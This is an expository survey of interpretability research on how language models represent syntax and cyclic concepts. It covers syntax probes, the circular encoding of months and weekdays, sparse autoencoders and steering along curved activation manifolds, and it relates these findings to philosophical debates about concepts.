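The Othello probes read the state of one square at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed a probe that reads a relation between two words, namely their distance in a dependency parse. A dependency parse is a tree that connects each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of steps between them along its branches. In "Cats sometimes chase mice", the words "cats", "sometimes" and "mice" all connect to "chase", so "cats" and "sometimes" are two steps apart in the tree even though they are next to each other in the sentence.

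Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether language models encode these distances even though nobody trains them on parse trees. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words, the structural probe predicts their distance as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

The matrix B picks out and rescales part of the activation space. Training adjusts B to bring the predicted distances as close as possible to the true distances in sentences that people have parsed, and the same B is used for every sentence.

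Suppose that the activations for the four words have just four numbers each:

- cats: (1, 0, 0, 3)
- sometimes: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- chase: (0, 0, 0, 1)
- mice: (0, 0, 1, 3)

The fourth number might record that "cats" and "mice" are plural nouns. With it included, "cats" is closer to "mice" than to "chase", with squared distances of 2 and 5. If B keeps the first three numbers and discards the fourth, the difference between "cats" and "chase" becomes (1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1. The difference between "cats" and "sometimes" becomes (1, −1, 0), with a squared length of 2. The squared distances for all six pairs of words are now right. Joining all the words by the shortest possible links connects each of the other three to "chase", which recovers the tree.

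The squaring is important. With ordinary distances, "cats" and "sometimes" could each be 1 from "chase" and 2 from each other only if "chase" were exactly halfway between them. "Mice" would then have to be opposite both, which is impossible.

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on two early language models, ELMo and BERT. It placed 82.5% of the links correctly with the best layer of the larger BERT model, and 77% with ELMo. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9% right. A version of ELMo whose context-reading layer had random weights reached 59.8%, so most of the structure depends on what the models learned. The probe also needed only a small part of the activation space, since it stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions out of about a thousand.

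These distances don't capture what kind of link connects two words or which word depends on the other. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added this information with a polar probe. The distance between two words indicates whether they are linked, and the direction of the difference between them indicates how. Training aligns the differences for the same type of link and puts those for different types at right angles. In the four-word example, the links from "chase" to its subject, adverb and object lie along three separate axes. The probe could recognize the subjects of all other sentences if they were displaced from their verbs along the same axis as "cats".

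One test compared two randomly chosen pairs of links, one pair of the same type and one of different types. The differences read by the polar probe were more similar for the matching pair about 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe. When a link counted as correct only if the probe also got its type and direction right, the polar probe scored 70% on the larger BERT model, 63% on Llama 2 and 61% on Mistral.

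The probes are less accurate on difficult sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) built sentences that separate distance in the tree from distance in the text. Both probes tended to link nearby words. When adverbs moved a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. The probes also did badly on deeply nested clauses, though overall they still found links far more accurately than a baseline using the untransformed activations.

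The structural probe changes the answer to the unit question from single activations to pairs of words, because adding the same vector to every word's activation would leave all the probe's predictions unchanged. But the polar probe shows that a relation can have its own direction, so the format question should not treat relations and directions as alternatives. Neither probe helps answer the content question, because atomists also accept that concepts combine into structured thoughts.

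### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe may have learned to compute a property that the model never represents. For example, the nonlinear Othello probe could compute each disc's color from other information. As *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains, a probe tests only whether a model encodes a property in a form the probe can extract.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a high score would show that the probe can memorize them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy. That is weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech if the probe also gets 95% of the random labels right, and much stronger evidence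 if it gets only 60%. The untrained networks in the Othello and parsing experiments similarly show how much a probe can extract from a model that has learned nothing.

Neither kind of control shows that the model uses the information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared structural probes with models' choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most models, in about 40% to 60% of cases, either the probe found the crucial link but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the probe missed the link but the model chose the right one. The probe could be at fault, or the models could choose by some other means, but accurate probing did not explain the choices. Such criticism has affected the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax, counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

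Intervention is the more direct remedy. The Othello experiments are a good example because the rules of the game determine exactly how the model's predictions should change. Researchers rarely have such a precise standard for language. An intervention can also fail because the method of changing the activations is poor, even if the model uses the concept.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) encountered this problem in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* when they turned parts of Jerry Fodor's theory into tests. In *Concepts*, Fodor requires concepts to apply to things in the world, to be shareable, to combine into larger thoughts, and to act as causes and effects in the mind. He also holds that people learn many of their concepts. Lovering and Pavlick did not test this condition because they thought few would deny that neural networks meet it.

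The researchers used artificial images of shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. The researchers tested five image networks. Three had already trained on large image collections, two of these on images with captions. The other two learned only from the artificial images.

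Lovering and Pavlick tested whether concepts apply to the right things by changing one property of an image at a time and checking whether the predicted name changed accordingly. The networks' predictions were correct about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training images in each class had the same colour, the networks with prior training still reached about 75% accuracy on images without that pattern (guessing would give 5.6%), but the other two networks did worse.

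The researchers next tested whether a concept stays the same in different combinations. They trained linear detectors for properties such as "vertical" on some classes and applied them to new ones. All five networks largely passed, although accuracy was only about 75% when each property appeared in just one training class. The networks also largely passed a test of whether concepts are separable. After the researchers removed the direction that best distinguished the layouts, detectors could no longer identify the layout but could usually still identify the shape and outline.

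All five networks failed the test of whether concepts act as causes. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the layout concept, a network should have been unable to distinguish classes that differ only in layout, but its accuracy stayed far above chance. One explanation is that the part that names the classes uses a separate representation for each combination of concepts, much as a sparse autoencoder can have one latent for blue squares. Another is that the removal was incomplete. They removed only one direction at a time, and removing more damaged the other concepts too. They therefore attribute the failure to the networks and the analysis methods together, and allow that newer methods might reverse the result.

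In the separability test, the researchers removed all three layouts together, so the result doesn't show whether "vertical" could survive without "horizontal" to contrast with it. That question matters most in the dispute between atomists and relational theorists. The researchers also studied concepts within one image, while Fodor's atomism is about whether a system could have one concept without having any others.

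### Which concept did the probe find?

Even a probe that passes every test so far may be mislabeled. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses an image network that learned to recognize airfields and hangars. Researchers found a part of it that responded to aeroplanes and took it to represent the concept AIRPLANE. But the network might have been detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that the situations in which someone uses a word do not determine what it refers to. Any set of examples fits many concepts, so a probe trained on examples could have found any of them.

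Better examples, such as photographs of shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes, can rule out some candidate concepts. Räz recommends artificial images and combinations of methods. However, someone has to think of a rival concept before testing for it. An automatic method that chooses from a fixed list of labels will find the best label on the list, even if the right one is missing.

"Mine" can be defined in two ways. Nanda and colleagues defined it by move number, so that black discs were "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs at even-numbered ones. It can also be defined by whose turn it is, which gives the same labels in most positions. But an Othello player with no legal move has to miss a turn, and afterwards the two definitions give opposite labels until someone misses another. A probe trained and tested only on games without missed turns would score equally well whichever concept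 the model represented.

Researchers could distinguish the two definitions by switching a disc's owner in the model's activations after a missed turn and checking which moves the model then predicts. This would work because only the player whose turn it actually is can use a disc to trap others. The test would settle the choice between these two definitions, but it would not distinguish either one from a third that agrees with it in every game tested so far.

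## Months of the year and the circle they form

The months of the year are hard to place on a line because their order is cyclic. A line from January to December puts those two months at opposite ends, although they are adjacent in the calendar. A circle keeps every month next to the ones before and after it, but it needs two dimensions. A probe that separates "mine" from "yours" needs only one direction, because it has only two alternatives to distinguish.

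Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In both models, one group produced a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and another produced a circle of months.

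### A test for features that do not split

Every point in a plane has two coordinates, so the circle could be just two ordinary features plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a feature can be split. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation of the axes, its two coordinates are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent. Separate directions for dog breeds would never be active together if each dog has only one breed.

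The circle of months does not split into two independent coordinates, or into two coordinates that are rarely both non-zero. Suppose the circle has radius 1. A month with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, and a month with a horizontal coordinate of 0 must have a vertical coordinate of 1 or −1. However the axes are rotated, each coordinate carries information about the other, and most months have non-zero values on both.

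Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index is the least information that the two coordinates carry about each other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that lies within a narrow strip across the plane. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th on a combination of the two. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

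The circles are evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis but are consistent with its additive part, because a model can add points from different planes just as it adds directions.

### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues also gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, even though it has the circles too.

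To test whether the larger models rely on the circle, the researchers changed the activation at the word for the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day or month. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

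So the models read the day or month from the circle, but this does not show how they do the sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does this even though the word "August" has its place on a circle, and a natural method would be to rotate halfway round from there to February.

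Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the part of the activation that carries the sum from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model still distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, so it had not yet converted the total into a month. A circle for the answer appeared only in later layers. They studied only one model, and other models may use rotation instead.

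The gaps between the points raise another doubt about the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When the researchers pushed "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

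Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They tested only weekdays, so the months could differ. But a smooth curve drawn through a few points is not evidence that the model uses the curve.

### From word counts to a circle

Nobody gives a language model a diagram of the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words appear near each other in text. If Pᵢ is the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together, they measure the association between the words as

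Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The association between two words is 0 when they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as that. Earlier work had shown that programs like word2vec choose a list of numbers for each word so that the dot product of any two lists approximately matches the association between the two words. Because each list has fewer numbers than there are words, the match cannot be perfect, and the program keeps the largest patterns in the table of associations.

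The derivation assumes that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February are as closely associated as June and July. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has an association of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbour and 1 with the opposite season. (The real measure cannot exceed 2, but the scale does not affect the argument.)

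| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Multiplying the table by a list of numbers, one per season, gives each season a new number equal to 4 times its own number, plus 2 times each neighbour's, plus the opposite season's. The table's main patterns are its eigenvectors, the lists that this multiplication only rescales. An eigenvector's eigenvalue is the factor by which it is rescaled.

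- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (9, 9, 9, 9), so its eigenvalue is 9.
- (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (3, 0, −3, 0), so its eigenvalue is 3.
- (0, 1, 0, −1) becomes (0, 3, 0, −3), so its eigenvalue is also 3.
- (1, −1, 1, −1) stays the same, so its eigenvalue is 1.

The second and third lists are the cosine and sine of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. To turn the eigenvectors into coordinates, we scale each to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Winter then has the coordinates (1.5, 1.22, 0, 0.5) and spring has (1.5, 0, 1.22, −0.5). Their dot product is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, which matches the table.

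The first coordinate is the same for every season. The next two place the seasons in order at four evenly spaced points on a circle, with winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22). The last coordinate is smaller. It raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The same reasoning works for twelve months. Shifting a wave along the calendar always gives a mixture of the sine and cosine waves with the same frequency, so a table whose rows are shifted copies of one another has waves as its eigenvectors. One pair of waves completes a single cycle per year and gives the circle, the next pair completes two cycles, and so on.

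Symmetry alone does not guarantee that the circle will be the most prominent pattern; association must also fall as the interval grows. If each season had an association of 4 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 2 with its opposite, the eigenvalues would be 8, 2, 2 and 4. The strongest pattern that distinguishes the seasons would then be (1, −1, 1, −1), which groups winter with summer. Karkada and colleagues found that association in English Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the interval, and derived the size of each wave from the rate of decline.

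### Tests on real text

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found the predicted circle of months, though "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. They found a similar circle in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B, where "May" took its expected place when the prompt made clear that it was a month. For historical years, which do not repeat, the theory predicts an open, rippling curve, and the researchers found one in both the embeddings and Gemma. The theory also predicts that the main patterns among US states vary gradually across the map, and they confirmed this in word embeddings, Gemma and a text-embedding model.

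In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on the months of the year, using a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average association at each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation in the table, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The months' first four coordinates matched the predicted ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

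The proof covers only word embeddings. A language model learns from whole passages and adjusts its activations to the context, so its agreement with the theory has been observed but still needs an explanation. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models learn simple pair statistics first and build on them.

### Removing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the associations between months by removing those associations from the table used to make their word embeddings. They set the association between every pair of months to 0, the value for chance, and left every other entry unchanged. (The paper's abstract describes the test differently, as removing every sentence in which two months occur together.) With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order, though the researchers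 left "May" out when they computed the circle's axes. The dot products between months also came close to the original associations, although these were no longer in the table.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". The researchers propose that all these words depend on a hidden variable, the time of year a text is about. Each word is most common at a particular point in the year, and two words occur together more often when their points are close.

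A small example shows how the hidden variable produces the symmetry. Suppose that "ski" and "December" are each 1.5 times as common as usual in texts about winter, half as common in texts about summer, and average in the other two seasons. Within each season, the two words occur independently. Averaged over the four seasons, they appear together

(1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 1.125

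times as often as chance predicts. For a winter word and a spring word with the same pattern, the figure is exactly 1, and for a winter word and a summer word it is 0.875. Only the interval matters, and no writer ever had to choose one word because of the other.

Thousands of seasonal words make the yearly cycle one of the largest patterns in the table. Erasing the links between months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to disturb such a pattern. Embeddings with one dimension per word could reproduce the erased entries, but with only 1,000 dimensions the program has to keep the broad patterns and ignore small exceptions.

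To test this account, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the links between months erased. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared. This is good evidence that seasonal words carry the information about the months' order, although the researchers had identified those words by their similarity to the months in ordinary embeddings.

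### Other symmetries

The shifts that move every month by the same number of places are one example of a symmetry group, a set of rearrangements that leave the table of associations unchanged. Storan and colleagues proved that any such group determines the possible coordinates of the embeddings, just as shifts around a cycle lead to sine and cosine waves. The text determines the size of each pattern.

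Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a map from the models' activations to positions in the sky, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. This worked in six of the models, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, not much more than the radius of a typical constellation. The researchers asked whether word statistics could explain why the objects lay on a sphere.

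If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The three broadest give an object's position on the sphere, and the next five add finer patterns. Storan and colleagues found the predicted sequence in five of the seven models.

The evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. In four old stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the word statistics placed the objects roughly in their true positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics followed the angles in the sky. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed no such relation. The guides show that some text contains the pattern,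 but not that the models learned it from such text.

### One feature or twelve?

These results leave open whether the circle is one feature with twelve values or twelve features in a ring. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley take the first view in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, so "time of year" is one feature and 1 March is one of its values. A feature that is either present or absent, as in the atomistic account, is the special case with a single value. They found that the dates of the year form a loop in text embeddings from OpenAI.

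Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a reason to take the second view. They trained small networks to compress and then rebuild a record of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage. Each word had its own direction by design, so there were certainly twelve month features. With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve directions formed a circle. "Christmas" lay close to "December", and the overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". With more dimensions, the month directions moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle faded.

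This suggests that a circle can be an efficient way to store separate features that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues contrast such cases with networks that need a quantity for a calculation. They trained another network to determine whether one US city was, for example, north-west of another. It learned a map of the cities' coordinates, even though no two cities occurred together more often than others. The months in Llama look more like the first case, because the model adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating. But the interventions of Engels and colleagues show that it also uses the angle to identify the month in its input.

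The circle is a good reason to analyze the months as a unit, because twelve separate labels would not reveal their order. It is weaker evidence that a feature's content depends on the others. As in the five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues, the other features affect where "March" lies but not which word it stands for.

### Is March its place in the year?

The derivation gives Saussure's notion of value a mathematical form. A word's row in the table lists its associations with all the other words, and its position in the embedding is a compressed version of that row. The fit is not exact, because in Saussure's example *mutton* limits what *sheep* applies to, and a table of associations does not directly record what any word applies to.

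In the experiment with erased links, the circle survives without any direct link between the months. The position of "March" must therefore depend largely on its associations with the rest of the vocabulary, rather than on its contrast with "February" and "April". A relational theorist can accept this, but it requires a more thorough holism.

The hidden variable gives the atomist a better argument. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, each word has its own link to the time of year, and the association between two words follows from their separate links. "Ski" and "December" are associated because both are linked to winter. On this account, the relations between words are by-products of a link each word has on its own, as a causal theory of content would predict.

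The hidden variable is the time of year that a text is about, which is not quite the same as the actual time of year. December is midsummer in Australia, even if English Wikipedia associates it with winter. The curve formed by embeddings of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. A large enough collection of novels with an invented calendar could produce the same circle for twelve months that do not exist. The circle therefore cannot by itself establish a link between the words and the world. Karkada and colleagues go too far when they describe similar structure for colours, learned only from text, as a form of perceptual grounding. That structure directly shows that the way people write about hues preserves their order.

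The meaning of "March" is also more than its position on the circle. "Christmas" and "December" point in nearly the same direction on the circle but have different meanings. A relational theorist can answer that the two words differ along the embedding's many other dimensions, but then meaning depends on a word's position in the whole space, and the circle is only a small part of that space.

The circle also leaves out the starting point that Llama's arithmetic requires. To add six months to August, the model has to treat August as the eighth month, but a perfectly symmetric circle has no first month. It may not even distinguish the months from one another. The connection between "August" and 8 is still a relation between concepts, so it does not help the atomist. It supports relational theorists who look for meaning in what a model does with a concept as well as in where the concept lies.

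## Extracting and steering along curved structures

Researchers knew to look for the circle of months because they already knew the calendar. They have no such prior knowledge for most families of concepts in a model, and a list of separate latents can hide them. In May 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, began a series of studies arguing that researchers should look for whole shapes instead of single directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of rhymes for "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" lie at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor ones such as "wire" at the other end. The SAE latents that reconstruct this curve have labels that don't mention rhyme, such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and descriptions of the sides of triangles.

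Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that curved structures give better control over models, so it matters how much each result depends on choices the company's researchers made.

### An activation as a sum of points

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points, each from a different shape:

x = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

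For a text about a hot Tuesday, p₁ might be Tuesday's point on a circle of weekdays and p₂ a point near the hot end of a curve of temperatures. The circle and the curve are manifolds, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. The researchers call this an additive mixture of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero, then each point is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, and the formula becomes the linear representation hypothesis. The new model still adds its parts together, but the parts don't have to be directions.

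Bhalla and colleagues use this model because it lets them prove results that they can then check in a language model. They do not claim that real networks fit it exactly. They are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They say it is an open problem whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found a circle for days of the week, a helix (the shape of a coiled spring) for years, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. Temperatures and ages each formed a line.

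### Spanning, tiling and dilution

An SAE has only directions, so it needs several latents to represent a curved shape. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees and each month 30 degrees after the last. Two directions at right angles span the plane of the circle, so two numbers are enough to locate any month. March, at 60 degrees, has the coordinates 0.5 and 0.87. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a shape when the same small group of latents spans it in this way and only their strengths change from point to point. (A real SAE needs at least three latents for a circle around zero, because their strengths cannot be negative.)

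An SAE can also tile the circle, with twelve latents that each respond to one month. The researchers compare this to place cells in the brain, which each fire when an animal is in a particular place. Dilution combines aspects of both arrangements. It uses many latents, as tiling does, but their patches overlap, so several are active at each point. March might activate one latent for March, another for spring and a third for the first half of the year. All three arrangements can reconstruct the circle accurately, so reconstruction error can't be used to determine which one an SAE has learned.

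A sparsity penalty favours tiling for the same reason it favoured a single latent for blue squares. Representing March takes a strength of 1 if it has its own latent, but a total of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 if the SAE uses the two directions at right angles.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized SAE will capture a shape if its reconstructions are accurate, some of its latents span the shape exactly, and no two directions in its dictionary are too similar. For a shape that lies in a plane, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. A dictionary that tiles the months does not meet this condition, because the directions for neighbouring months have a similarity of 0.87.

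### Artificial shapes and Llama's activations

To see which arrangement SAEs learn, the researchers first built data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each test activation was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents, varied how many could be active at once from 3 to 25, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each shape. Capture was best with about four active latents. With many more, the SAEs showed dilution.

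Four active latents is surprisingly few, because each shape needs between one and four dimensions. Four shapes together need about ten on average, which is more than four latents can span. The best number of active latents also depends on what is measured. When the researchers looked instead at which latents were active together, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. On average, reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape needed, so the SAEs had not captured the shapes compactly. For the years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers classify this as dilution.

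The latents of different SAEs matched poorly overall, but their activity on a single shape was very similar across SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs share the shapes but not the individual latents. This is partly to be expected, because any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their arrangement.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

To recover a shape from an SAE, researchers must identify which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this can miss latents that span the same shape but point at right angles to one another. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active.

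They record each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The probability of a pattern of on and off latents is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other given the states of all the others. If two latents are often on together only because each tends to be on with a third, their coupling is close to zero. Latents that span a shape have positive couplings because they are active together, while latents that tile a shape, such as one for Monday and one for Tuesday, have negative couplings because they rarely are. Both signs are evidence of a shared shape, so the grouping uses only the size of each coupling. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder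 to find.

The researchers compared several measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

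This test is small, and the researchers used labels to choose the nine latents. Couplings also cannot distinguish parts of one shape from separate concepts that often occur together, such as salt and pepper. The researchers therefore check whether each group's activity has only a few dimensions. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire describes the method as a success but expects new architectures to find shapes more efficiently.

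One such architecture is the block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced for image models. It divides the latents into small blocks and limits how many blocks, rather than how many latents, are active, so a block of two or three directions can represent a whole shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that these featurizers still tile curved shapes and split features, although a new rule for selecting blocks significantly reduced the splitting. Replacing single directions with blocks therefore does not guarantee that each block will match one of the model's own shapes.

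### Do curved shapes explain why SAEs fail?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many known problems with SAEs come from using directions to describe curved shapes. Retraining an SAE produces different latents because there are many equally good ways to tile a circle. Steering with one latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the shape. Automatic labels can mislead because each describes only a small patch of the shape, as in the rhyme example.

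The explanation for retraining fits the unstable latents in GPT-2, which covered much the same region after each run. But Gerasimov and colleagues produced similar instability with features in a flat plane, so a feature needs more than one dimension to cause it but doesn't need to be curved. Nobody has shown that the word fragments and punctuation in the descriptions of the GPT-2 latents form smooth families like the months. The nine coloured shapes show that an SAE can choose misleading units even when every underlying feature is a direction. Curved shapes plausibly explain latents that represent families such as weekdays, but they probably don't explain every failure.

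### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving a model's activations along a curve changes its behaviour more naturally than moving them in a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. For each answer, they averaged the model's activations at layer 28 over all the questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

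They did the same for the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs is the ordinary distance between the square roots of their probabilities, times a constant.

A circle shows why a straight path might fail. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from any day, while the path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. But between neighbouring days, the curved path is only about 3% longer than the straight one. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies the same idea to steering between personas, notes that the two methods are equivalent where a manifold is locally flat.

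Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

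The correlations in the table compare distances between activations, measured either along their curve or in a straight line, with distances along the curve of outputs. The deviations measure how far the outputs strayed from that output curve during steering, summed over the whole path.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along curve | Deviation, straight line |
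|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, deviation was 2.8 times as great on the straight paths.

The researchers also worked backwards from a path along the curve of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve of activations with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search was limited to the 32 dimensions in which the model's activations vary most, which may have made a match more likely.

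Another experiment used an arrangement that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model had to predict a neighbouring word. Its activations formed a curved sheet, and moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the vertical position on the grid while leaving the horizontal position almost unchanged.

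### How much depends on the set-up?

The researchers drew the curved path through the average activation for Tuesday and then the one for Wednesday, so it is not surprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" along it. A fairer comparison would be a chain of short straight lines through the same averages. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama along such chains, and its outputs also changed smoothly. The experiments therefore show that passing through the intermediate answers helps, but not that the path between them has to be curved. This fits Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that Llama has seven separate weekday states that happen to form a ring.

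The correlations of 0.999 are also less impressive than they look. Suppose there are 100 ages and the gaps between neighbouring ages have a standard deviation of half their average size. Even if the sizes of the gaps in the activations were unrelated to those in the outputs, distances along the two curves would still have a correlation of about 0.99, because ages that are far apart have many gaps between them on both curves.

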